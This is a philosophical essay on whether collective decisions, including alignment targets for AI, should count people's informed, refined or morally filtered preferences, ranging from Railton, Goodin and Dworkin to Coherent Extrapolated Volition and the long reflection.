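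That condition seems right, and it is useful to anyone who briefs citizens. A participant who wants to know whether a vaccine is safe is asking for the trial results, so a change of mind after reading them is easy to defend. If the participant changes their mind again after watching harrowing film of patients, that may be more like the effect of the rousing finance lesson.

### An adviser needs a standard

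In his own objection to Railton, Shemmer grants that the adviser, a person's informed self, exists and asks how the adviser is supposed to decide. If the adviser wants leisure for himself and hard work for the actual person, it doesn't follow that hard work is good for the actual person, because the adviser may be perverse. Sobel even suggested that an adviser might find his actual self so pathetic that he would wish him dead.

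The obvious fix, requiring the adviser to be benevolent, makes the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means promoting their well-being, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. The same problem arises when an adviser with a trained palate loves expensive wine but wouldn't recommend it to his actual self, who would enjoy it too little to justify the price. The advice is sensible, but to give it the adviser must already have an idea of what is worth having.

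Shemmer therefore requires instead that the adviser be able to justify the advice, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. Suppose the informed self has undergone a religious conversion, which the evidence permits but does not require, and now wants the actual person to convert too. The actual person hasn't had that experience, so it would be unreasonable for them to convert on this advice, and the adviser can't justifiably recommend it. Shemmer thinks this requirement makes the theory coherent but wrong about well-being. If the religious life would be deeply rewarding for this person, most of us would say it was good for them, even if no one could have justified it to them beforehand.

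Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, finds a different circularity in Railton's account. David is miserable in a foreign city and doesn't know about a music festival near his flat. If only his informed self can tell whether the festival is good for him, then what is good for David ultimately depends on what David thinks is good. If we infer that it is good for him from his present love of music, then his good depends on his present desires, and Railton wanted it to be independent of them. If David has no feeling for music now, and we infer that the festival is good for him because he would become a fan, Zhuang sees no reason for the actual David to go.

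The last of these claims is the weakest. Parents who tell a child "try it, you might like it" give a good reason, as Sobel says about butter pecan ice cream. If David would enjoy the festival once he was there, his present indifference doesn't count for much.

### Does desire need improving at all?

In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) thinks that philosophers gave up on actual desires too soon. Suppose a thirsty man wants to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. Philosophers usually conclude that satisfying this desire would be bad for him, so only informed desires can count. Heathwood replies that drinking is good for him in itself but bad overall, and that a theory of actual desires can explain both.

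In his theory, a person's welfare over a stretch of life is

W = (total intensity of satisfied desires) − (total intensity of frustrated desires)

Only desires for things wanted for their own sake count. Suppose the man's thirst has an intensity of 5, and the illness would frustrate desires with a total intensity of 20, such as his wishes to eat, work and be free of nausea. The sum is 5 − 20 = −15 if he drinks and −5 if he goes thirsty, so going thirsty is better by 10. This calculation doesn't use what he would want if he were informed. But if his life were to end just after the drink, before the illness began, he would be better off having drunk. The same reasoning applies to avoiding the dentist. The patient really doesn't want the drilling, but the later toothaches would frustrate more desires than the drilling would.

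Heathwood also requires that a person still want the thing when they get it. Someone who orders a vacuum-powered haircutting machine after watching late-night adverts gains nothing if he no longer wants it when it comes. If he is delighted with it, he is better off, and Heathwood sees no reason to object that clever marketing created the desire.

This is a strong reply as a theory of what makes a life go well, but it doesn't justify a tool in taking people's answers at face value. The thirsty man will still ask for the river water. To learn that he'd be better off without it, someone has to forecast the illness and everything he will want while he is ill. Heathwood's theory is also of little use for the far future. Because it requires the desire and its object to exist at the same time, a wish about the year 2500 can't contribute to the welfare of anyone who will be dead by then.

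Fumagalli (2025) takes a middle position in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He distinguishes *ideal* preferences, which require complete information and unlimited reasoning, from *informed* preferences, which people can form from accurate information and considered judgment. The criticisms by Loeb, Rosati and Sobel apply to ideal preferences, which Fumagalli rejects as untenable. Informed preferences can be incomplete and partly inconsistent, and how much a person must know to form them can vary with the person and the choice.

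He then defends informed preferences against five objections:

- *People have no inner rational agent.* The test concerns what the preferences are like, whatever process produced them, and P* shows that an evaluator can apply such a test without assuming a hidden ranking.
- *Nobody can reconstruct the preferences.* An evaluator can often work from the consistent core of someone's choices, and from eye-tracking and factual questions. Where answers still vary, the result can be a range.
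- *Satisfying a preference doesn't make a life better just because the preference is informed.* Many cases are uncontroversial, and rival theories have disputed cases of their own.
- *"Preference" has several meanings.* Different models and policies may suit different ones.
- *Something more basic, such as desire, should replace preference.* Theories of desire are just as divided, including about which desires count and whether they must be informed.

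Fumagalli answers the inner-agent objection well and makes a good decision in dropping ideal preferences, but his argument for the central claim has a gap. He says that satisfying well-informed preferences tends to give people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying ill-informed ones. But if welfare is the satisfaction of informed preferences, satisfying them can't merely tend to produce welfare. The claim makes more sense if the payoffs are good for some other reason and informed preferences are a fairly reliable guide to them.

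### Preference as welfare and preference as evidence

The philosopher David Enoch, whose argument Sobel is answering, compares desires to a watch. Replacing the battery makes sense because the watch can get the time wrong. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, a new battery would have no point. Enoch argues that improving people's desires likewise makes sense only if something is good for them independently of those desires.

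Sobel replies that information has another purpose, which is to help people want the thing itself rather than an inaccurate picture of it. The woman who longed to marry her sweetheart wanted the marriage she imagined. This is a good answer, and it supports a more modest test than full information, because a person needs only an accurate idea of their options for this purpose and most other facts are irrelevant.

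Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson argue that people's preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for them if they are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it. On this *evidential view*, welfare does not consist in satisfying preferences. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012), Hausman concludes that there is little reason to satisfy preferences when they are not good evidence of welfare.

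How preferences should be collected and used depends on whether satisfying informed preferences is what welfare is, or whether preferences are only evidence of welfare. Suppose that 70% of a town's residents want a bypass, and a study finds that people who live near such roads sleep badly and are less happy than they expected to be. On the first view, the study is information to give the residents, and those who understand it and still want the bypass for themselves are better off with it. On the second view, the study is also evidence about welfare, and could outweigh even the answers of residents who have read it. Anyone collecting preferences would then have to check what people know, whether they are answering for their own benefit, and whether they usually judge such things well.

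The evidential view avoids having to define a perfectly informed person, but Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that its supporters still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough. Fumagalli doubts that anyone can show this without a theory of what the preferences are evidence of. Hausman rightly answers that we know, even without a full theory, that health, happiness and enjoyment generally make lives better. But that knowledge is not enough to rank options that trade one of these against another, and Hausman concedes that the conditions for trusting preferences often do not hold.

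The evidential view counts people's preferences as evidence of what would benefit them. Preferences fail as evidence most clearly on questions about humanity's future, where people are mostly not trying to report what would benefit themselves. A government may still have to count their answers, as moral judgments or because equal citizens are owed a say, but the evidential view doesn't supply either reason.

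### Giving people the facts and asking again

An organiser can run some informed-preference tests. The simplest is to ask people a question, give them specified information, check that they have understood it, and ask again. Tasting ice cream in varied orders is also a test an organiser can run, and so is Brandt's method if someone fixes the facts and the number of exposures. A test that requires full information about every possible life can't be run, because nobody can supply that information.

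Railton warns that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to change them, so in the practical versions some participants should answer twice without receiving any information in between. If their answers change as much as everyone else's, the information didn't cause the change. Randomly assigned groups should read the material in different orders. The organisers should keep both sets of answers and label the second set with what people had read, for example "after reading the safety data", because "informed" suggests that nothing further could change their minds.

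By that standard, the extinction experiment shows only what people say when prompted to consider the long-term consequences, not what they would say with full information.

People also test their preferences in everyday life. As Zhuang describes Railton's view, Lonnie might happen to drink something clear, feel better, and gradually come to want it whenever he is ill. People who make the same kind of choice many times can learn what is good for them in this way, without an adviser. But a decision about whether humanity should live for five hundred years or hand its government to machines may come only once, and those who make it may not live to see how it turns out. Two campaigners on opposite sides can each claim that fully informed people would agree with them, and no observation will prove either wrong.

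## Excluding preferences on moral grounds

Suppose researchers develop a safe treatment that lets people live for five hundred years, and the organisers of a worldwide consultation ask who should get it. One participant wants to keep it from a neighbouring country because she hates the people there and would enjoy outliving them. She knows the relevant facts, reasons well and gives the same answer however the question is worded, so she has no error to correct. The organisers would need a moral reason to exclude her preference. *Preference laundering* means excluding preferences from a collective decision because of their content or origin, even if they involve no error.

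The wishes of two other participants show how hard it is to find the right reason for excluding a preference. One would give up his own place so that strangers in poor countries could have the treatment. The other believes that God sets the length of a human life, and wants to ban the treatment for everyone, including nonbelievers. All three participants' wishes are about other people's lives, so a rule that excludes the first participant's wish may also exclude the other two.

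### Why malice can win a fair count

Utilitarians who count every preference, weighted by its strength, expect spiteful preferences to be outweighed. R. M. Hare argued that victims' suffering outweighs the satisfaction of those who hate them in any case we are likely to meet. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answers that the hatred need not be intense if enough people share it. Suppose a policy would take 1,000 units of welfare from each of 10,000 people and give each of 8 billion others a hundredth of a unit of satisfaction. The losses come to 10 million and the gains to 80 million. A consultation of all humanity, unlike one in a village, could plausibly involve such a ratio.

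Giving spite less weight doesn't solve the problem. At a quarter of its full weight, the satisfaction in this example still comes to 20 million, twice the losses. At any weight above zero, the satisfaction of enough haters would outweigh the losses, which is why Chang would leave such satisfaction out entirely.

### Goodin's case for filtering what goes in

Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, distinguishes two ways to keep malice from determining policy. An *output filter* rules out certain results, whatever people want. Individual rights mostly work like this, for example by forbidding a government to deny anyone treatment because of their nationality. An *input filter* excludes certain preferences before they are counted.

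Filtering out spiteful preferences can lead to different decisions from guaranteeing rights. If everyone has a right to a treatment, a participant who hates her neighbours can still ask to put them last in the queue. The organisers could take the order of the queue off the agenda too, but then nobody could argue that the oldest or sickest should go first. An input filter would exclude her spiteful preference and leave the order of the queue open to debate.

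Goodin objects to relying on rights alone, first because it is hard to say which area of life the rights should protect. They can't just protect "actions that affect nobody else", because almost everything affects somebody. John Stuart Mill meant actions that don't harm the interests we ought to treat as rights, but we can't apply that definition unless we already know what those rights are. Goodin's second objection is that a state shows disrespect through its attitudes as well as its acts. If officials add up how much people would enjoy humiliating a minority, the state has treated that enjoyment as a reason for the policy, even if a court then blocks it.

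Goodin also wants to show that a *want-regarding* morality, one that judges outcomes only by how well they satisfy what people want, can justify input filters from its own materials. His first argument is that choices can misrepresent preferences, which is a matter of correcting errors. The other four go further:

- *Mutual forbearance.* Each person gives up the wish to meddle in other people's lives if they give up the wish to meddle in hers.
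- *Wishes about one's own wishes.* Someone may be spiteful and wish he were not. Ignoring his spite respects what he wants on reflection.
- *Implied wishes.* A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt has plans that depend on staying alive. Those plans may imply a preference for wearing it, whether or not he admits this.
- *The logic of adding up preferences.* The reason for counting people's preferences at all may also be a reason not to count some of them.

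Goodin uses the third of these against the sadist, drawing on Hegel's discussion of master and slave. A sadist gets more pleasure from kicking a man than from kicking a dog because the man has a dignity that the dog lacks. If public policy reduced people to the status of dogs, this extra pleasure would disappear. The sadist's own preferences therefore imply that the state should uphold human dignity, even if he demands the opposite.

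This argument is ingenious but doesn't prove much. A sadist could want the state to respect everyone's dignity except that of his own victims. The woman who wants to outlive her neighbours needs only for them to die first, not for anyone to recognise their dignity. Appealing to people's wishes about their own wishes doesn't exclude her hatred either if she is proud of it. Mutual forbearance works better, but only among people who might one day need the same restraint from each other. Goodin admits that some minorities are so permanent that the majority will never need their forbearance, and that only moral principle explains why a majority would tolerate rules protecting them. His argument against malice therefore depends mostly on the logic of adding up preferences, which he takes from Harsanyi.

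### Which wishes about other people should count?

Harsanyi's test of information and sound reasoning doesn't remove spite, so he separately excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, he argues that we have a duty to help satisfy other people's preferences because we owe them goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another out of malice. He still counts the sadist as a member of the moral community but gives his hostile preferences no weight.

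This argument explains why spite should be given no weight, however many people share it. The list of excluded preferences is harder to defend. Suppose a poor participant says that nobody should have the treatment unless everybody can. She may envy the rich, or she may think it unjust for wealth to determine who lives for centuries. Her ranking of the options is the same either way, so an organiser who removes envious rankings has to guess her motive. Resentment is also a common response to real injustice, so a rule that excludes it will most affect people who have been treated unjustly. Harsanyi himself said that moral philosophy still lacked a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

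The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin sorted preferences by their content, which avoids most of the guesswork. A *personal preference* is about a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, and an *external preference* is about what other people should get. Dworkin would count only personal preferences. For example, a white applicant's preference for a segregated law school is external if he holds it out of contempt for black people, but personal, and therefore counted, if he only wants less competition for a place. By the same rule, the organisers would ignore a participant's preference for excluding her neighbours if she held it because she hates them, but count it if she wanted to shorten the queue.

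Dworkin at first called counting external preferences a form of double counting. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a preference of strength 10 for getting the last course of treatment, and three of Ann's friends each have a preference of strength 2 that she get it. Ann wins by 16 to 10 because she is better liked. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that each friend's wish counts only once, and that ignoring it would undercount the friends. Chang thinks the charge of double counting assumes what it should prove, and Dworkin later said that it only summarised his argument.

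Dworkin's fuller argument is about a Nazi who wants the preferences of Jews to count for less. Utilitarianism requires officials to weigh everyone's preferences equally, which implies that the Nazi's view of justice is false. Dworkin thinks officials can't consistently work both to defeat that view and to satisfy it. Chang replies that there is no strict contradiction, because one can think a theory false and still count its supporters' disappointment as bad. It would be odd, though, for officials to make some people's lives worse to please others whose theory they reject. The argument also applies to every theory of justice that competes with utilitarianism, including generous and egalitarian ones.

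Chang follows Dworkin in excluding external preferences, but would count moral beliefs when they shape how people want to live their own lives. Dworkin would disregard even an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more, because it depends on a view about what others should get. Taken literally, this rule gives a planner a reason to push the ascetic into consuming more, or to stop environmentalists from recycling. Under Chang's exception, a believer's wish to refuse a treatment would count, but her wish to ban it for others would not.

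That line is right in easy cases, but the two kinds of wish can be hard to separate. The believer may also want to raise her children in a community where people accept a natural death. That wish is about her own life, but others can frustrate it by living for centuries. Dworkin faced the same difficulty with people who don't want to see pornography in the street. He thought that nobody could separate their taste from their disapproval, and he would allow restrictions based on such mixed motives only if they did no serious damage to the people restricted. A rule about where clinics may advertise could pass that test, but a ban on life extension would fail it because it would shorten other people's lives by centuries.

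C. Edwin Baker, whom Chang also discusses, proposed a narrower exclusion, covering only preferences that deny the equal worth of persons. This table shows whether each rule counts the three wishes:

| Rule | Spite towards neighbours | Generosity to strangers | Religious ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi: exclude hostile preferences | No | Yes | Yes, if it is a personal wish without ill will |
| Dworkin: exclude all external preferences | No | No | No |
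| Chang: exclude external preferences, but count moral choices about one's own life | No | Only his wish to give up his place | Only her wish to refuse treatment |
| Baker: exclude denials of equal worth | No, if she thinks the neighbours matter less | Yes | Yes |

The entry for the religious ban under Harsanyi's rule is conditional because he based social welfare on personal preferences, including personal concern for others, and kept people's moral judgments separate. He later agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, even altruistic ones.

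### What happens to generosity

Dworkin's rule of excluding all external preferences removes too much. The man who would give up his place still has some wish to live longer himself, and the rule counts only that wish.

Sobel (1998) points out in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* that counting generosity as though it were part of a person's own welfare also has a drawback. Suppose Ann has no friends with a view on who gets the treatment, but she cares about Ben and would be glad, with a strength of 4, if he got it. Ben cares only about himself. He now wins by 14 to 10 because Ann is kinder than he is, so this way of making collective decisions rewards people for being selfish.

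Sobel's solution is to separate how much weight people have from how they use it. Under his *autonomy principle*, each informed person has an equal share of weight and decides which concerns to assign it to, knowing how the shares will be combined. Ann can use her share for herself and tie with Ben, or give it to him and have no complaint when he wins. The principle also helps with the dispute between Dworkin and Hart. Dworkin had replied to Hart that preferences differ from votes because someone who adds a wish for Ann's success to the sum gives up none of the weight of their other wishes. With a fixed share, Ann's friends can help her only by giving less weight to themselves.

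The principle doesn't filter out spite, since people could use their whole share to harm their neighbours. They would have to give up their say on everything else to do it, which should discourage people who feel mild ill will but not those with a determined hatred.

Excluding altruistic preferences would be disastrous for a consultation about the far future. Apart from anyone who expects the new treatment to work, no participant expects to be alive in 2500, so hardly anyone has a personal preference about that year. Suppose a town can bury its toxic waste safely, or use a cheaper method that will leak in four centuries. The cheap method would save every resident 1 unit, but every resident also cares, with a strength of 3, about the people it would poison, so they all prefer the safe method. If the organisers count only personal preferences, the cheap method wins unanimously.

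Chang would handle this case by giving priority to unanimous preferences and applying a rule of fairness only when people disagree. But if even one resident cares nothing for later generations, the residents no longer agree, so the exclusion applies again and the town buries its waste cheaply.

Dworkin didn't want this result. He said citizens may campaign and vote for foreign aid, or for conservation on behalf of later generations, because they think justice requires it. He objected to treating the popularity of a moral view as part of the argument that it is right. The organisers could therefore leave the residents' concern for the future out of an estimate of the residents' own welfare, and still report that all of them think it wrong to poison people in 2500. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly point out that AI developers often fail to say whether the preferences they collect for training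 are about the rater's own interests or about what is good overall. If a system adds up a mixture of the two, the total may not measure either.

Some evidence suggests that people already put their private interests aside when they decide together. Goodin calls this *self-laundering*. He cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers who had said how they would vote on public works often voted differently after a village meeting, where the good of the community became increasingly important. People also vote for projects that will hardly begin to pay off before they die, even though their chance of dying gives them a reason to discount future benefits. By mid-twentieth-century death rates, that discount would be about 0.4% a year for a forty-year-old American and 2.15% for an Indian of the same age. At the second rate, a benefit fifty years away is worth only about a third of the same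 benefit now.

Goodin's explanation is that a single vote almost never changes the result, so people use it to take a moral stand. That fits the examples, though they are few and other explanations are possible. The explanation also implies that self-laundering conflicts with Dworkin's rule, because citizens who launder their own preferences suppress the private ones and express the public ones, which Dworkin would not count. Self-laundering also won't remove every kind of malice, as Goodin accepts. A public meeting may embarrass someone who merely enjoys cruelty, but it gives a platform to someone who is cruel on principle.

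### Preferences shaped by a lack of options

Some preferences seem suspect because of how people came to have them. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, writing in the collection edited by Sen and Williams, asks how utilitarians should treat the fox's preferences. If they take these preferences as given, they must conclude that keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. Elster calls a preference *adaptive* if a person has come to want only what they can get, through a process they neither chose nor noticed.

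A preference alone does not show whether it is adaptive. A woman who is content with very little may have resigned herself to it, or she may have trained herself to want less, which Elster considers a form of freedom. To tell whether a preference is adaptive, he looks at what happens when the options change. Suppose a farm worker moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If he has learned something about city life, he should still prefer the city after moving back. If he then prefers the countryside again, he had probably just adapted to wherever he was.

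Elster also suggests a more formal test. Let S₁ and S₂ be two sets of available options. A person's preferences fail the test if, for some x and y, the person ranks x strictly above y when S₁ is available and y strictly above x when S₂ is. They can still pass if the person becomes indifferent between x and y, or stops being indifferent. In Elster's example, a free man would rather be free than be a prisoner in a camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is in the camp and can't leave, he ranks being a guard above being free. Losing the option of freedom has reversed how he ranks the two, which suggests that his preferences are not fully his own.

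Elster uses the Industrial Revolution to show what is at stake. Suppose that industry made people richer but also taught them to want more. With invented numbers for total satisfaction, the history might look like this:

| | Life before industry | Life with industry |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the old wants | 10 | 8 |
| Judged by the new wants | 4 | 7 |

People with the new wants would not go back, because their satisfaction would fall from 7 to 4. But they are less satisfied than their grandparents, who were at 10, so a utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must conclude that industry was a mistake. A utilitarian who uses only rankings reaches no conclusion, since people with each set of wants rank their own way of life higher. Elster rejects both results. He thinks having wants that did not come from a lack of options can be worth some frustration. Sen and Williams add that a person under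 a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, and that freedom may still be valuable for that person.

The obvious objection to discounting adaptive preferences is that it silences the people who are already worst off. Elster's account strengthens the objection, because he says people with few options are more likely to have adapted to them. If a poor villager tells the organisers that she doesn't need a clinic, and they ignore her because poverty has lowered her expectations, she loses her say as well, and comfortable people decide what she would have wanted.

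This is a good reason not to delete her answer, but the organisers need not treat her contentment as a reason to build the clinic somewhere else. They can count everything she asks for without taking her low expectations as evidence that she should get less. They can also give her real access to a clinic for a while and then ask her again. Elster worries that a general policy of letting people try alternatives would leave them better informed but with less character. That is a fair worry about sending people to live in the countryside every second year, but it applies much less to a clinic.

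People who are not poor also adapt their preferences to the options they have. No one has ever had the option of living for five hundred years, and many people say that such a life would be tedious or unnatural. They may be right, or they may be dismissing what they cannot have. If organisers excluded every preference that a lack of options might have shaped, they would have to ignore much of what humanity thinks about death. When they suspect that a preference was shaped this way, they would do better to ask again once the options have changed than to exclude it.

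### Counting everything and protecting people with rights

The alternative to all these filters is to count every preference, even the nasty ones, and limit what the majority can do with the result. Sen and Williams describe a man who wants a woman not to read a certain book, and who cares more about this than about what he reads himself. If she has a right to choose her own books, he can express his wish and she can still read the book, so nobody needs to find out whether he is motivated by prudery, spite or concern for her soul.

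If the organisers of a consultation don't exclude preferences on moral grounds, they don't have to judge participants' motives. This is a major advantage when there are millions of participants, because motives are easy to hide and misjudge. A spiteful person who learns that the organisers discard spite will talk about fairness instead. Believers may also accept a result that goes against them more readily if the organisers counted their view than if they excluded it.

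Rights work as output filters only if they are specific, and they don't help with choices that violate nobody's rights, such as the order of the queue. Input filters have a practical weakness too. The main input filter Goodin proposes is a rule against voicing degrading reasons in the legislature, similar to the existing rules against insulting other members. He concedes that legislators could still pass a racist law for reasons they no longer state, and that the rule would be little more than a polite fiction. He values it because dignity depends so much on gestures. But a minority facing expulsion needs a law against expulsion more urgently than it needs polite debate, and Goodin accepts that output filters can serve as a second line of defence.

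*Position* (2026) argues against aligning AI systems with aggregated human preferences. It proposes that developers instead commit to minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let systems adapt to people's differing values only where those values respect the standards. Requiring accuracy and honesty helps protect against a system that flatters its users. But requiring lawfulness protects a hated minority only if the law does, and a malicious majority can often change the law.

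Someone must also decide what the limits are. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes a democratic approach in which people choose the principles for AI through discussion and voting, instead of a system continuously adding up their views. It also reports the concern that methods for combining preferences can't settle who has standing. A vote on which preferences to exclude has the same problem, because the organisers must first decide whether a spiteful participant's vote counts. Goodin points out that rights depend on the majority too, since constitutions can be amended. He takes some comfort from how rarely majorities have seriously tried to repeal constitutional rights they think little of.

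Rights can protect people who don't exist yet in a way that no filter on preferences can. Future people cannot submit preferences, and excluding other people's spiteful preferences doesn't add theirs to the count. A rule against leaving them a poisoned water supply protects them even if none of today's participants cares what happens in 2500.

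## What humanity would want after long reflection

A designer could ask what people would want if they had improved their own judgment as far as they wished, instead of deciding which tests to apply to their preferences. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the goal of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should be to predict humanity's *extrapolated volition* and act on that prediction. Extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had developed further together.

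LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry on an online forum about rationality and AI, illustrates the idea with two boxes. Fred wants the diamond that is in one of them and picks box A. A friend who knows the diamond is in box B helps Fred by handing him B, because he chose A only to get the diamond.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is still the most ambitious attempt to define refined preferences for humanity as a whole. But according to an older version of LessWrong's entry, Yudkowsky considered his paper on it obsolete almost immediately. The paper had confused a procedure for deciding what a superintelligence should do first with a description of a good world to live in. His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, advises against making CEV the goal of the first advanced AI, which should do limited tasks instead.

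### The four clauses

Yudkowsky describes the better conditions in four clauses. The first three examples below are from Arbital.

| What people would want if they… | What improves | Refinement applied | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | Beliefs about facts and outcomes | Full information | A friend asks for orange juice, but the fridge has only lemonade, so you bring lemonade |
| "thought faster" | The number of arguments a person can weigh | Sound reasoning | A long talk about what revenge does to civilisations persuades someone to give up a feud |
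| "were more the people we wished we were" | Self-knowledge and self-control | Wishes about one's own wishes | A campaigner against green shoes discovers that bitterness towards their wearers is behind the campaign |
| "had grown up farther together" | The shared experience that shapes judgment | None of the tests for individuals | Two hostile peoples lose their fear of each other after generations as neighbours |

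The first two clauses come close to Harsanyi's test of facts and careful reasoning. The third is less straightforward, since Arbital concedes that more self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. Joe regrets eating cake when he looks in the mirror, but he would have regretted going without it when he was in the cafeteria, so he seems to have conflicting wishes about what kind of person to be.

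The fourth clause accounts for how people form their views with others. But growing up together can mean that equals debate each other or that a large culture absorbs a small one, and the AI would have to determine which of these to model.

No clause removes malice. If someone's hatred survives knowledge, argument and self-scrutiny, it goes into the result.

### What coherence requires

"Coherent" means that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, much as P* ranks two options only where a person's choices agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a rogue machine from turning them into paperclips, but people would disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machine and leave the toppings alone. In a remark that LessWrong quotes, Yudkowsky says that where wishes diverge, the AI should keep acceptable options open and "not try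 to decide itself".

If people's extrapolated wishes had nothing in common, Arbital advises rethinking the definition of extrapolation, since it may be at fault. It also warns against doing this a dozen times, because the version finally accepted would probably be the first whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

Agreement does not have to be unanimous, and a minority that cares more about an issue can outweigh the majority. Arbital refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament whose members can use most of their influence on the issues they care about most. If 95 people would each get a benefit of 1 from a practice that hurts animals, and 5 people each oppose it with a strength of 30, the opponents prevail by 150 to 95.

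Weighing wishes by strength seems to conflict with leaving disputed matters alone. If the AI stays out of the dispute over the animals, the 95 carry on as before, but if it weighs the wishes by strength, it stops them. Keeping options open works for pizza because each person can eat a different one, but many people also care about what happens to others. One commenter on Arbital points out that such wishes almost always compete, because fulfilling any of them takes resources.

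Weighing by strength can also reward cruelty. In Bostrom's original version, if the parliament fails to agree, a lottery makes one member dictator. Thomas Cederborg found that this gives enormous power to people who want others to suffer. Suppose they are 1% of the population, and the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as an ordinary person's heaven is good. For everyone else, the lottery is then worth

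0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The others would find this slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would let the cruel 1% have all the resources in exchange for a promise to do no harm. Yudkowsky accepted the objection and added that anyone who misses the point, potentially including himself, is not reliably smart enough to build CEV.

### Reflection that takes place

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that once humanity has made itself safe from extinction, it should hold off on irreversible steps and spend as long as it needs working out what future it wants. He calls this the *long reflection*. People would actually argue, experiment and change their minds, so nobody would have to predict the result.

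A long reflection demands extraordinary restraint, because every government, company and movement would have to refrain for generations from settling the matter early, whether by force or by building something that nobody could undo. The people who began the deliberation would not live to finish it.

Time alone doesn't improve judgment either. Arbital explains that an AI should not simply predict what civilisation will think in a thousand years, because by then people might have altered their brains and accidentally left themselves in permanent bliss. The same accident could end an actual reflection. Its organisers would need a standard for telling a good change of mind from a bad one, such as whether it came from new facts, more arguments or better self-knowledge. These criteria are close to Yudkowsky's list, so the long reflection still needs a list like it.

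### One person, several destinations

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there are many ways to idealise the same person, that these may lead to conflicting values, and that there may be no fact about which is right. If a woman would become a hermit after a century of solitary study and a politician after a century of debate, there is no single answer to what she would want on reflection. This problem remains even if a fully informed self is possible, which Rosati and Sobel doubted.

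Arbital gives the example of a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could bring what the diner would pick from all three, what the diner would enjoy most, or what the diner would ask for after learning that these preferences go in a circle. These could be different pizzas. The helper could also leave the choice to the diner and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. Any of these approaches is good enough for dinner, but choosing among futures for humanity requires more care.

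Under Yudkowsky's full formula, the AI would extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish it to. This doesn't help if the way they would wish it to extrapolate also depends on the procedure used to find out. It leads to the same regress as asking people which of their conflicting choices should count. Carlsmith concludes that at some point people have to decide which kinds of reflection to trust, and cannot leave the decision to an idealised self.

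Prediction has one advantage here over an actual long reflection. A powerful enough AI could run thousands of deliberation procedures and act only on the conclusions they all support. A long reflection happens only once, so nobody would know where it would have led if its first century had gone differently. Its participants could reduce the risk of depending on a single starting point by having several communities deliberate separately and compare results. Either way, there may be little common ground.

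### Whose wishes go in

Extrapolating what humanity would want requires choosing whose preferences to start from. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from those of all living humans, weighted equally. A commenter on Arbital lists other possibilities, such as weighting people by their present influence or including everyone who has ever lived. By common estimates, more than 100 billion people have ever lived, so with equal weights the living would have less than a tenth of the say.

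Non-human animals are the hard case. Arbital gives three reasons for leaving them out:

1. If we ought to care about animals, our extrapolated selves will discover this and protect them. If we are wrong about it, including them would make the error permanent.
2. Extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as to rule over other suffering animals.
3. People disagree about animals, and those who care can spend their share of influence on protecting them. Animals can't support the project or object to it, so leaving them out doesn't threaten an agreement among humans.

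As Arbital points out, the first two reasons would also justify extrapolating only the people who build the AI, since their improved selves would discover whether to care about everyone else. The case for including all humans but no animals therefore rests mostly on the third reason, which is about keeping the peace. But Arbital includes young children and uncontacted tribes, who, like animals, can't support or block the project. It includes them partly because ignoring powerless living people would be unkind and partly because they will live in the resulting future, and both reasons also apply to pigs.

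Critics of extrapolating only human preferences compare it to extrapolating only men's. Men might conclude on reflection that women matter equally, but women should not have to rely on that. The analogy is strong, though it supports counting animals' interests more clearly than extrapolating their wishes. A pig can suffer, and an AI can give weight to that. But a pig that understood moral philosophy would be so different from the actual pig that its wishes would hardly be the pig's own.

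Yudkowsky also considers the possibility that most people are selfish at heart, and that their extrapolated selves would vote to keep artificial people as slaves. Under his proposal, the AI first extrapolates everyone, then lets the extrapolated selves of the project's contributors approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. If the contributors reject that too, the AI shuts down. The second attempt is preference laundering, even though the project was designed to avoid choosing values. The contributors can only say yes or no, which limits their power, but the Arbital proposal would weight their votes by contribution, so a rich funder could have a large share of the veto.

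In a long reflection, the starting base is whoever takes part. This group changes as young people join and old people die, and animals depend throughout on people to speak for them.

### Endorsement that nobody has given

Predicting that a patient would agree to an operation is not the same as getting their consent. Surgeons rely on such predictions when a patient is unconscious, but only because they cannot ask. An AI carrying out coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would also rely on predictions of what people would want, even though it could ask them and they might say no.

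Arbital imagines ancient Greeks who build a CEV machine, look at its plan and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they overrule the machine, they lose the benefit of its better judgment. If they don't look, they can't catch a fault that would turn their world into paperclips. Arbital suggests letting one person look and answer only "proceed" or "stop". That might prevent a disaster, but everyone else would live under a plan they had never seen.

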